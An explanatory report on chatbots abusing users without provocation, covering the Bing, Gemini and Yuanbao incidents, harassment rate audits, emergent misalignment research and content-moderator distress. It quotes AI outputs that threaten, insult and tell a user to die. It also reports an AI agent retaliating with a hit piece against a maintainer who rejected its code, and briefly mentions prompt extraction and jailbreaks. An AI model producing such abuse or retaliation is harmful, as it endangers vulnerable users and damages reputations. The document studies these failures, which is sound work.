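# Psychological harm to users from unprompted abusive AI outputs

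## What is unprompted abuse by an AI system, and which cases are known?

Unprompted abusive output is text from an AI system that insults, threatens or degrades a user, or urges them to harm themselves, when the user neither asked for it nor provoked it. When AI systems produce abusive text, the user has often elicited it deliberately, by setting up a role-play or trying to trick the system, but it occasionally appears during ordinary tasks such as help with homework or code. The best-known example is from November 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini told a student in Michigan to "please die".

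Researchers have hardly studied how unprompted abuse by AI systems affects users. Estimates of the harm therefore rely on a few press interviews and on research into related subjects, such as online harassment between people and the work of content moderators, who check whether posts, images or AI outputs break a platform's rules.

### Three tests

Abuse by a chatbot is "unprompted" if the user's message did not call for it, even though a chatbot normally produces text only after its user has typed something.

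Directed abuse targets the person reading it. A graphic account of a massacre may disturb a reader just as much, but it is about other people, so findings about one kind of exposure may not hold for the other.

Hostile or disturbing text is solicited output if the user requested it, whether through a role-play, a test or a jailbreak (an input designed to get around a system's safeguards). Someone who asks for an insult has at least some warning.

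Whether anything in the conversation explains the abuse is a matter of degree, and it is the hardest of the three questions to judge. A practical test is to cover the hostile message, read everything above it and ask whether a sensible reader would have expected hostility. *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a video that spread in October 2026, in which a TikTok user answered an AI job interviewer in gibberish. The interviewer replied that this was "an absolute waste of my time" and questioned whether he was having a breakdown. The words were abusive and aimed at him, but he had fed the system nonsense on purpose, and irritation is a fairly natural continuation of an interview that has gone so wrong.

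The definition covers more than rudeness during office work. Unwanted sexual messages, of which users of Replika have complained, can pass the same tests. (Replika is a companion chatbot, an AI system sold as a friend, partner or confidant.)

### How a model can produce hostile text without hostile intent

The program inside a chatbot is a language model. It builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the whole conversation so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the steps:

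P(reply | conversation) = P(token 1 | conversation) × P(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × …

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already chosen. If the first few words of a reply are hostile, more hostile words become much more likely, because hostile text usually stays hostile. This is probably why the known failures tend to be whole passages of abuse in a consistent style rather than single rude words in a polite paragraph.

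The probabilities come from training. Developers first fit the model to an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text probably includes Reddit, 4chan and other places where people talk to each other without a filter, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told National Public Radio for *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023). Further training then makes helpful, civil replies far more likely and abuse less likely, but not impossible. A product that answers tens of millions of people a day has many chances to produce even very unlikely replies.

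A model can produce abuse this way without any wish to hurt anyone or any opinion about the reader. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that much human communication follows set patterns, which models have become very good at reproducing without a deep understanding of what the words mean. Expressions of contempt also follow set patterns, so models can reproduce them too.

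### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. The chatbot used OpenAI's technology and often called itself Sydney, an internal Microsoft code name. Within days, testers were posting screenshots of belligerent replies.

Bing's chatbot produced some of the harshest abuse in a conversation with O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press. *Is Bing too belligerent?* describes the long exchange, which was about news coverage of the chatbot's mistakes. The replies included denials of the mistakes, a threat to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods, comparisons to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and a claim to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. They also included insults about his being short and ugly, with bad teeth. According to Allyn, the belligerence began only after O'Brien asked whether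 Microsoft should shut down the chatbot because of its errors. O'Brien knew that the software had no feelings about him, but he told Allyn that you can "intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still find yourself "deeply unsettled".

This case is near the edge of the definition of unprompted abuse. He had not asked for insults, and it was fair to ask about a product's errors, but the conversation had turned into an accusation and a denial, which could plausibly continue as a quarrel. The case of Marvin von Hagen fits the definition less well. TIME reported that von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student, had set out to test the chatbot's limits. He extracted what looked like its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. *AI #1*, by TheZvi, reproduces a later reply to him that described him as a potential threat and included the line "My rules are more important than not harming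 you".

A much clearer case began when a user asked for cinema times for *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released in December 2022. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, reports that the chatbot insisted it was February 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user pointed out the error, the chatbot threatened to end the conversation unless he apologised. TheZvi quotes another line from the exchange: "You have not been a good user". The abuse was mild compared with what O'Brien received, but the user had done nothing to provoke it beyond correcting a date.

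Some outputs disturbed testers without insulting them. Allyn includes the account of Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who received declarations of love and was told that he did not really love his wife. Roose said afterwards that he could not sleep that night.

Microsoft offered an explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. The company thought that this took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never see it. But O'Brien reports defensive replies after just a handful of questions, which fits badly with the first claim. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that the bad conversations were "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands". That may well be right, although a company hears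 mainly about the cases that people publish. Microsoft then capped the number of consecutive questions on a topic.

### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults, with his sister Sumedha beside him. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the date as 13 November 2024 in its entry *Vidhay Reddy*. Reddy's questions were routine. The last, which Republic World reprints, gave a figure for American children living in households headed by a grandparent and asked whether a statement was true or false.

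Gemini's reply to the user opened, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It called him a waste of time and resources, a burden on society and a blight on the landscape, and ended, "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please."

In one interview, CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy called the message very direct and said that it scared him "for more than a day". In another, CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, he added that his heart had raced, that he had slept badly in the following days, and that he had experienced "a sort of post-traumatic stress". His sister told CBS News that she had not felt such panic in a long time and had wanted to throw all her devices out of the window. Both said that such a message could push someone who was alone, in a bad state and already considering self-harm to act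 on those thoughts, whereas Reddy had family in the room.

Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. It told Information Age that this was an apparently isolated incident, specific to one conversation, and that it was disabling further sharing or continuation of that conversation. "Non-sensical" is a poor description. The reply made no sense as an answer to a true-or-false question, but it frightened the Reddys because it was coherent, grammatical and unmistakably about its reader.

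Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot. He denied doing anything to incite it, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether such manipulation was possible. Outsiders can't easily rule out manipulation completely, but Sumedha Reddy had posted a link to the conversation along with her screenshots, and Google treated the output as a failure of its own product.

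Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, suggested to Information Age that the model had produced text "based on the theme of the conversation, which was negative". Reddy's questions had touched on the abuse of old people and on absent parents. That theme may partly explain the output, but it would not have led any human reader of the log to expect it. On all three tests, this is the clearest case of extreme abuse on record.

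### Yuanbao, January and February 2026

Yuanbao is a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, which has built it into the messaging app WeChat. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao daily. On 2 January 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *YuanBao*, a user with the handle Jianghan complained on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted him while he was asking for changes to some code.

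The Star's *It's HAL out there* reports that the insults came twice within two hours, that the prompts contained no sensitive language, and that the user posted screenshots and a screen recording. In separate replies, the AI told him to "get lost", called a request dumb, and asked whether he couldn't debug the code himself. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) translates a longer passage in which the AI asked why he was so annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time every day. TechNode wrote that multiple users had screenshots, while the other two reports mention one user.

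Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Many readers had guessed that an exasperated employee was typing the replies, but the company said it had found no human author in its logs. It added, in Li's translation, that "the user did nothing wrong to trigger this response". The case is unusually useful because the developer checked its own records and agreed that nothing had provoked the abuse. In other cases, that claim rests mostly on the user's word or on a log that outsiders have to interpret.

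The next episode came on Chinese New Year's Eve, in February. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture and then requested several rounds of changes. TechNode reported that the image he got back had an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent confirmed the incident, apologised, and attributed it to abnormal outputs in multi-turn conversations. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, treats the incident as harm to the user's personality rights.

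In both episodes the user was asking for yet another revision. People sometimes lose their temper when someone keeps asking them for rework, so a model could have learned the pattern from human conversations. But two cases are very weak evidence for that idea, and Tencent has published nothing detailed enough to test it. The press reports contain almost nothing about the effect on the users, except that the first was "taken aback" and the second was frustrated.

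### What falls outside the definition

The largest group of excluded cases is abusive output that the user solicited. In a forum post, *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, a user of an experimental Google model describes rewriting its earlier replies as abuse until it produced abuse of its own, which amounts to a jailbreak. Role-play is a gentler way to solicit such output. Super Punch's *The stages of playing with GPT-3* (2023) relays an account from the newsletter Stratechery, whose writer coaxed Bing into discussing an imaginary evil AI called "Venom" and the revenge it might take on a user it disliked. This output was solicited because the writer steered the conversation there himself, even if the result was unpleasant to read.

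A chatbot that slowly goes along with a user's despair also falls outside this category, because its tone is affectionate rather than hostile, though the harm may be far worse than anything an insult does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, roughly seven. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, so these percentages cannot be generalized to all chatbot users. Most of the chatbots' messages contained flattery and agreement, and the danger developed over a long, affectionate exchange, whereas the Gemini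 message to Reddy came without any such buildup.

Finally, the target may be someone other than the user. In February 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, offered a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the library, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 11 February. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, denied having ordered or read the post, and published the instructions that set the agent's personality, including "Don't stand down". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator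 directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for the attack. But Shambaugh was not using the agent, and the post addressed the public about him. The likely harm is to his reputation, which makes the case more like defamation than like the Gemini message.

### Distress, disorder and how researchers measure them

Interpreting Reddy's phrase "a sort of post-traumatic stress", like much of the evidence, requires distinguishing distress from psychiatric disorder. Distress is unpleasant feeling, such as fear, shame or sadness, that may pass within minutes or days and is not in itself an illness. A psychiatric disorder is a diagnosable condition, such as depression, with lasting symptoms and impaired functioning.

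Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has an especially strict definition. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must also have symptoms from each of four groups: intrusive memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, darker moods and beliefs, and heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or a strong startle response. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause marked distress or interfere with ordinary life. For people who only see or hear details of what happened to others, exposure through screens and pictures counts only if it is part of their work, as it is for content moderators.

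Reddy reported fear for more than a day and poor sleep for some days. His account describes real distress, but not PTSD. It is also doubtful that a death wish from software that cannot act on it would count as threatened death. Such a message could still harm other users. The worry is that it could prompt someone already at risk, such as a user with current suicidal thoughts, to seriously harm themselves, even if it causes no new disorder.

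Most studies do not diagnose anybody. They hand out questionnaires and add up the answers, and a score above some cut-off marks a person as a probable case who might or might not receive a diagnosis from a clinician. To compare groups, researchers report an effect size, often Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose scores on a distress scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people who read an insult average 5 points more than people who did not. Then d = 5/10 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.5 puts the average insulted reader above about 69% of those who did not read an insult, so the two groups still overlap heavily. Statistical significance, by contrast, concerns whether chance alone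 could easily have produced a difference, and in a big enough sample even a trivial difference will be significant.

How strongly a finding supports a causal claim depends on the study's design. A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time. Suppose a survey of this kind found that people insulted by a chatbot were more depressed. The insults might have caused the depression, depressed people might use chatbots more and so receive more insults, or loneliness might cause both. Surveys sometimes find a dose–response pattern, in which people with more exposure have more symptoms. This strengthens the case for causation, but the same pattern would appear if unhappier people used chatbots more.

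A longitudinal study follows the same people over time. It can show whether the insults came before the symptoms and allow for how people felt at the start, but the groups may still differ in ways the study didn't measure. Only a randomised experiment deals with that problem directly, because it assigns people by chance to read either the insult or something neutral, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. However, these experiments are less realistic. An ethics committee is very unlikely to let anyone send "please die" to people with suicidal thoughts, so experimenters use milder words on healthier volunteers and usually measure the effects within the hour. The readers the Reddys feared for appear mainly in surveys, case reports, and lawsuits over deaths.

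## How often do AI systems abuse users without provocation, and why?

Nobody appears to have published a rate for unprompted abuse. Google described the Gemini message as something language models "can sometimes" do, and Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a low-probability anomaly, but neither gave a total number of conversations. Without that total, "rare" could mean one reply in ten thousand or one in a billion. Developers' counts of rule-breaking replies, audits of chat logs and laboratory tests all cover something broader than unprompted abuse, so they can put a rough ceiling on the rate, but none gives a good estimate.

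### Counts from live use and system cards

The best estimates of frequency come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covering four reasoning models of the GPT-5 series. Another AI model graded the last reply in each sampled conversation for various kinds of misbehaviour. Out of every 100,000 replies in live use, it marked 32.0 as harassment for GPT-5, 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 56.0 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4. It marked between 3.7 and 5.6 per 100,000 as self-harm content, depending on the model.

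Unprompted abuse can only be part of the harassment count, and probably a small part. None of the 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4 separates abuse of the user from harassing text about somebody else, or requested text from unprompted text. A cruel message that a user requested to send to a classmate would presumably add to the total. If the grader catches most harassment, the total is still an upper limit, and unprompted abuse in these models is unlikely to have exceeded about 70 replies in 100,000. It could easily have been hundreds of times rarer. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so the limit may not apply to them.

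The same team tested a way to forecast such rates. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000. The team finalized the forecast after the model's release but before looking at the results from live use. The measured rate was 63.4, so the developer's forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 even though it was based on real conversations.

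System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, are less useful here because a model's score on difficult requests is a poor guide to how often it abuses someone who asks a true-or-false question. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model followed the rules on harassment and threats in 65.3% of test replies in August 2025 and in 70.6% after an October update. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly, and the card states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI gave only a combined score for harassment and hate speech, 82.7%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than an earlier model to "challenging requests".

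### The classifier problem

Most large audits rely on a moderation classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as harassment. These classifiers are fairly good at recognising hostile words but much worse at identifying whom the words target. The clearest measurement of this weakness comes from research on users who abuse chatbots.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset. People had these conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, largely on a website for comparing chatbots. The researchers searched about 1.5 million user messages for word patterns that suggest hostility towards the assistant, and compared the matches with the messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier. The two methods mostly flagged different messages.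 The researchers then had an AI model judge the target of 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate. It judged that 18 of them targeted the assistant (8.1%, 95% confidence interval 5.2% to 12.4%). Most of the others were requests for toxic material, such as racist jokes.

Of the messages that both methods flagged, only 35% targeted the assistant. After correcting for errors of this kind, Zeng and colleagues cut their estimate of mistreatment from 3.00% of user messages to 0.90%. The methods also missed some mistreatment. In a small check of 29 messages that neither had flagged, four were mistreatment.

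The 8.1% figure describes what users typed on a test site in 2023, so it cannot be assumed to apply to what chatbots write today. If the same share did apply to GPT-5.4, about 5 of its 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 would target the user, and some of those users would have requested or provoked the abuse.

Unprompted abuse is even harder to find because it is rare. Suppose that one reply in a million is unprompted abuse, and that a classifier catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 harmless replies for each real case. Someone then has to read every flagged reply, along with the conversation before it, to find the real one.

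### Companion chatbots

The closest thing to a public count of chatbots' own hostility is *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), a study of companion products. It used screenshots that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar services posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An AI model that reads images turned them into more than 30,000 short dialogues, with an average of five or six turns each. OpenAI's moderation classifier then scored every turn from 0 to 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one turn scored above 0.5, a level the researchers treat as extremely harmful.

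That percentage describes conversations people chose to post, and people post the ones that shocked or amused them. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample over-represents extreme exchanges. We can't use it to estimate how often ordinary Replika users met hostility, but it may still help show who started the hostility.

The paper's claim that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful dialogue fits badly with its numbers. The researchers counted which side produced the first turn above 0.5, and their counts for the first four turns add up as follows.

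| Category | User first | Chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Self-harm | 164 | 70 |

Users wrote more harassing turns than chatbots only at the first visible turn, by 827 to 679, and chatbots wrote more at each of the next three. Chatbots wrote about 55% of all turns in the dataset and almost exactly the same share of the first harassing turns, so neither side seems to have started harassment more readily than the other. Self-harm is the only category in which users clearly went first.

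The figure of 2,339 is not a reliable count of unprompted abuse. Screenshots usually begin partway through a conversation, so they may leave out an earlier provocation, and many of these users were deliberately playing out violent or sexual stories. Still, the counts make it unlikely that companion chatbots of that period were abusive only when provoked.

When users turned harmful first, the researchers estimate that chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing turns and 60–70% of sexual and violent ones, and refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. For self-harm, polite refusals rose to about 12%. These percentages are rough because the AI model that classified the replies matched human annotators on only 61.3% of a sample of 100.

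### Why a clean test proves little

A developer might try to settle the matter by sending a chatbot thousands of harmless prompts and looking for abuse. If the abuse is very rare, finding none is weak evidence. Let p be the true probability that a reply is abusive. The probability of seeing no abuse in n independent replies is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

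p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no events, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/n. The last column of the table shows the chance that a test of each size would catch a failure that happens once in ten million replies.

| Replies tested, all clean | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Chance of catching a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1% |
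| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

A test of a thousand replies can find no abuse even if the true rate is high enough to cause a scandal every day in a popular product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. Misbehaviour that nobody is looking for yet has to be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice a new kind once it has appeared ten times, so with about 700,000 replies it can reliably detect only behaviour more common than about one reply in 35,000.

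The formula's bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the detector misses nothing. If the detector misses half of all cases, the bound doubles. The formula also assumes that test prompts resemble what people type and that replies are independent. But the risk can vary enormously from prompt to prompt, so repeating a safe prompt doesn't reveal the risk of another. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a test that ran each prompt 100 times. Most prompts never led to toxic text, and the overall rate for the model OLMo was 0.6%. But one unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-" drew toxic text from a LLaMA model in 27 of 100 runs and from OLMo in only 3.

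### Hostile text in the training data

The oldest explanation for abusive output is that models learn hostile language from the web and occasionally reproduce it. RealToxicityPrompts, a test set that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, became a standard way to study this. A model continues the beginning of a sentence taken from the web, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 replication, reports that 4.2% of the continuations by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, crossed the toxicity threshold, and that even non-toxic prompts could lead to toxic continuations.

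In newer models, the later stages of training make unprovoked toxic output much less likely. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of toxic text after a non-toxic prompt was 20.33% for the raw version of LLaMA 3.1 8B and 2.58% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 21.67% to 4.67%.

This is good evidence that models retain the ability to write abuse, but poor evidence of how often products do so, because the models are small and continuing a stranger's sentence is a different task from answering a user. It also doesn't explain why a model would produce abuse in one homework session and not in the many others like it. For that to happen, something in the conversation or the model must make hostile text more likely than usual.

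### Long conversations

Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing's outbursts, and Tencent blamed multi-turn conversations for the obscenity in its New Year picture. Long conversations may have this effect because they gradually outweigh the developer's instructions, so the model increasingly continues whatever pattern the conversation has set.

Research supports the narrower claim that models become more hostile when users provoke them with hostility. OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) summarises work at Lancaster University in which ChatGPT mirrored sustained hostility and escalated to insults and explicit threats. Chu and colleagues likewise found that a companion chatbot's harassment score tended to rise with the score of the user's previous turn.

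User hostility is also a confounder. Zeng and colleagues found that users' insults and threats accumulate over a session as people get frustrated. A model that only mirrors its user would therefore be more abusive in long conversations even if length itself had no effect. A fair test would compare polite conversations of different lengths. The evidence that length alone produces abuse is still mainly the companies' explanations.

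### Unusual formatting

Small typing errors can change the tokens a model receives. Many models treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so a message that ends in a stray space may produce a token sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Safety training might be less effective on such inputs.

The evidence is thin. After Reddy's conversation became public, other people experimented with it. PPC Land, a trade news site, relays a post on X by a user called sasuke_420, who wrote that the hostile replies came "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" and stopped after a short wait or a change of account. Someone else continued the conversation with "But I don't want to", and one of the drafts Gemini generated was an argument that the user's death would be best for everyone. This second result is less surprising because the conversation already contained "please die". A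 commenter on Google's developer forum, in *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, claims that Reddy's last message included stray text from the web page of an online test.

Formatting can affect a model's output in other ways. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer working with the later model Gemini 3 Flash reports that a trailing space changed which objects the model found in a photograph. But missing objects in a photograph is very different from urging someone to die, and none of these posts includes a controlled test of abuse.

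### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more surprising route. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be civil, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, some answers expressed a willingness to harm or kill people, though the training examples contained nothing of the sort. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

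How often this effect appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a plan to confront the person with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90%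 of the coding skill.

Changes inside the model may help explain this behaviour. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They then looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled the behaviour most strongly. Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the retrained versions behave better.

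In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features in four open models and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This links emergent misalignment to the training data. A model seems to learn hostile characters from that data, and later training can strengthen them by accident.

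Researchers disagree about how robust these findings are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that one apparent quick cure was largely an artefact of the length of the examples. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, can leave behaviour that standard tests miss and that reappears in contexts resembling the bad training data.

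These studies also measure something other than abuse of the user. Wang and colleagues, for example, count malicious intent towards humans and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, such as advice to rob a bank. Nobody has shown how often an emergently misaligned model insults the person it is talking to.

### Gemini and Yuanbao

Neither Google nor Tencent appears to have published a full diagnosis. Futurism lists two online theories about the Gemini message, that Reddy had set up a custom persona or had hidden a message in the conversation, and notes that Google did not blame Reddy when asked.

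Hostile training text is almost certainly part of the explanation for Gemini's reply, which reads like a villain's speech. Machines that tire of their questioners are common in science fiction. The conversation was long and its subject grim, which may have made such a speech more likely, and stray text or a trailing space could then have been enough to trigger it. If the reports of repeated hostile replies are accurate, this conversation was far more likely than the average one to produce them. Full emergent misalignment is a poor explanation, because a public chatbot that gave malicious answers to even 1% of ordinary questions would have drawn a great many complaints within hours.

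Yuanbao could also have learned its insults from ordinary training text, since programmers do write "get lost" and worse to each other. Tencent's remark about multi-turn conversations suggests drift, and in both episodes the user had repeatedly asked for changes. Emergent misalignment seems a poor explanation, even though the first case involved code, because the research concerns models that learned to write insecure code, and nothing suggests that Tencent trained Yuanbao on such material.

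Both companies could test these explanations far better than outsiders can, because they have the exact conversations and model versions. They could rerun each conversation several thousand times, do the same after shortening it, removing the stray characters or changing its subject, and compare how often the abuse recurs.

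## What has exposure to disturbing material done to content moderators?

Content moderators are the best-studied group exposed to disturbing material on screens. In two surveys, between a quarter and a third of them had moderate or severe distress, and those who saw distressing material every day scored worse than those who rarely did. But a study that followed moderators for up to 16 months on the job found no significant rise in trauma symptoms. This research mostly concerns trained workers who review material about other people day after day, so it is weak evidence of how a sudden insult from a chatbot affects a user.

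Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). Research on how this affects them is recent. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes only a few studies of reviewers' well-being, with little agreement on what to measure.

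### Surveys of distress

Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire called the CORE-10 (Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation). Its ten questions about the past week cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. People answer each from 0 (not at all) to 4 (most or all of the time), so totals run from 0 to 40. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, 13 or more is associated with clinical depression, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The total measures how distressed someone is but doesn't identify the cause.

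Spence and DeMarco gave the CORE-10, a distress questionnaire, to moderators at one international entertainment company. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 (80%) answered. Most respondents were men in Asia, with an average age of about 30 and less than two years in the role. Their average score was 10.7, and 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress (the abstract rounds this up to "over a quarter"). Another 24.4% were in the healthy range.

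It is hard to say how far above normal this is. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 in a general-population sample of 535 adults, which would make these moderators more than twice as distressed as other people. A later paper on African moderators gives the general average as 9.9, which would put these moderators close to normal. Spence and DeMarco also cite a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate-to-severe distress.

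About 29% of the company's moderators encountered distressing material daily, while the largest group encountered it less than once a month. After adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the role, moderators with daily exposure scored 4.68 points higher on the CORE-10 than those exposed less than once a month (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 8.27), a medium-sized difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. Scores for secondary traumatic stress (trauma-like symptoms from exposure to other people's traumatic experiences) followed the same pattern.

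Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but their numbers look more like a single increase in distress at daily exposure than a steady rise. Daily exposure was also associated with a score 4.49 points higher than weekly or monthly exposure, so the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points. Even among people exposed daily, 16 of 46 scored in the non-clinical range.

The survey can't show that the material caused the extra distress. Moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone already anxious or low may find more of the same content distressing. Moderators on the most disturbing queues may also have worse managers or tighter quotas.

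An earlier anonymous survey found more distress. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through social media and professional networks and asked them to pass the link on. Of the 213 who started, 188 completed the CORE-10. Among those, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress and only 6.9% were in the healthy range. Nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it, and moderators who felt damaged by their work had more reason to answer. That may explain why the company survey, with its high response rate, found less distress. The earlier sample also differed in that most of the moderators were women, many lived in Europe, and they had done the job for more than four years on average.

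A later paper, *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025), says incorrectly that 93.1% of the 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. The correct figure is 34.6%. The 93.1% includes everyone outside the healthy range, even people whose scores were low or mild.

The earlier survey also found more distress with daily exposure. But the link was no longer significant when the researchers added three features of the job to their model: supportive colleagues, feedback about how the work helps users, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good workplace helps protect moderators, which may well be true, but their analysis doesn't establish it. Guilt about breaks could be a symptom of distress, as they acknowledge. They would also need a different test to show that exposure does less harm to moderators with support than to those without it.

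Moderators' working conditions vary widely. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied.

| Survey | Completed the CORE-10 | How the researchers reached them | Moderate-to-severe distress |
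|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188 | Social media and professional networks | 34.6% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | One employer | 24.4% |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 | Online groups of African moderators | 55% |

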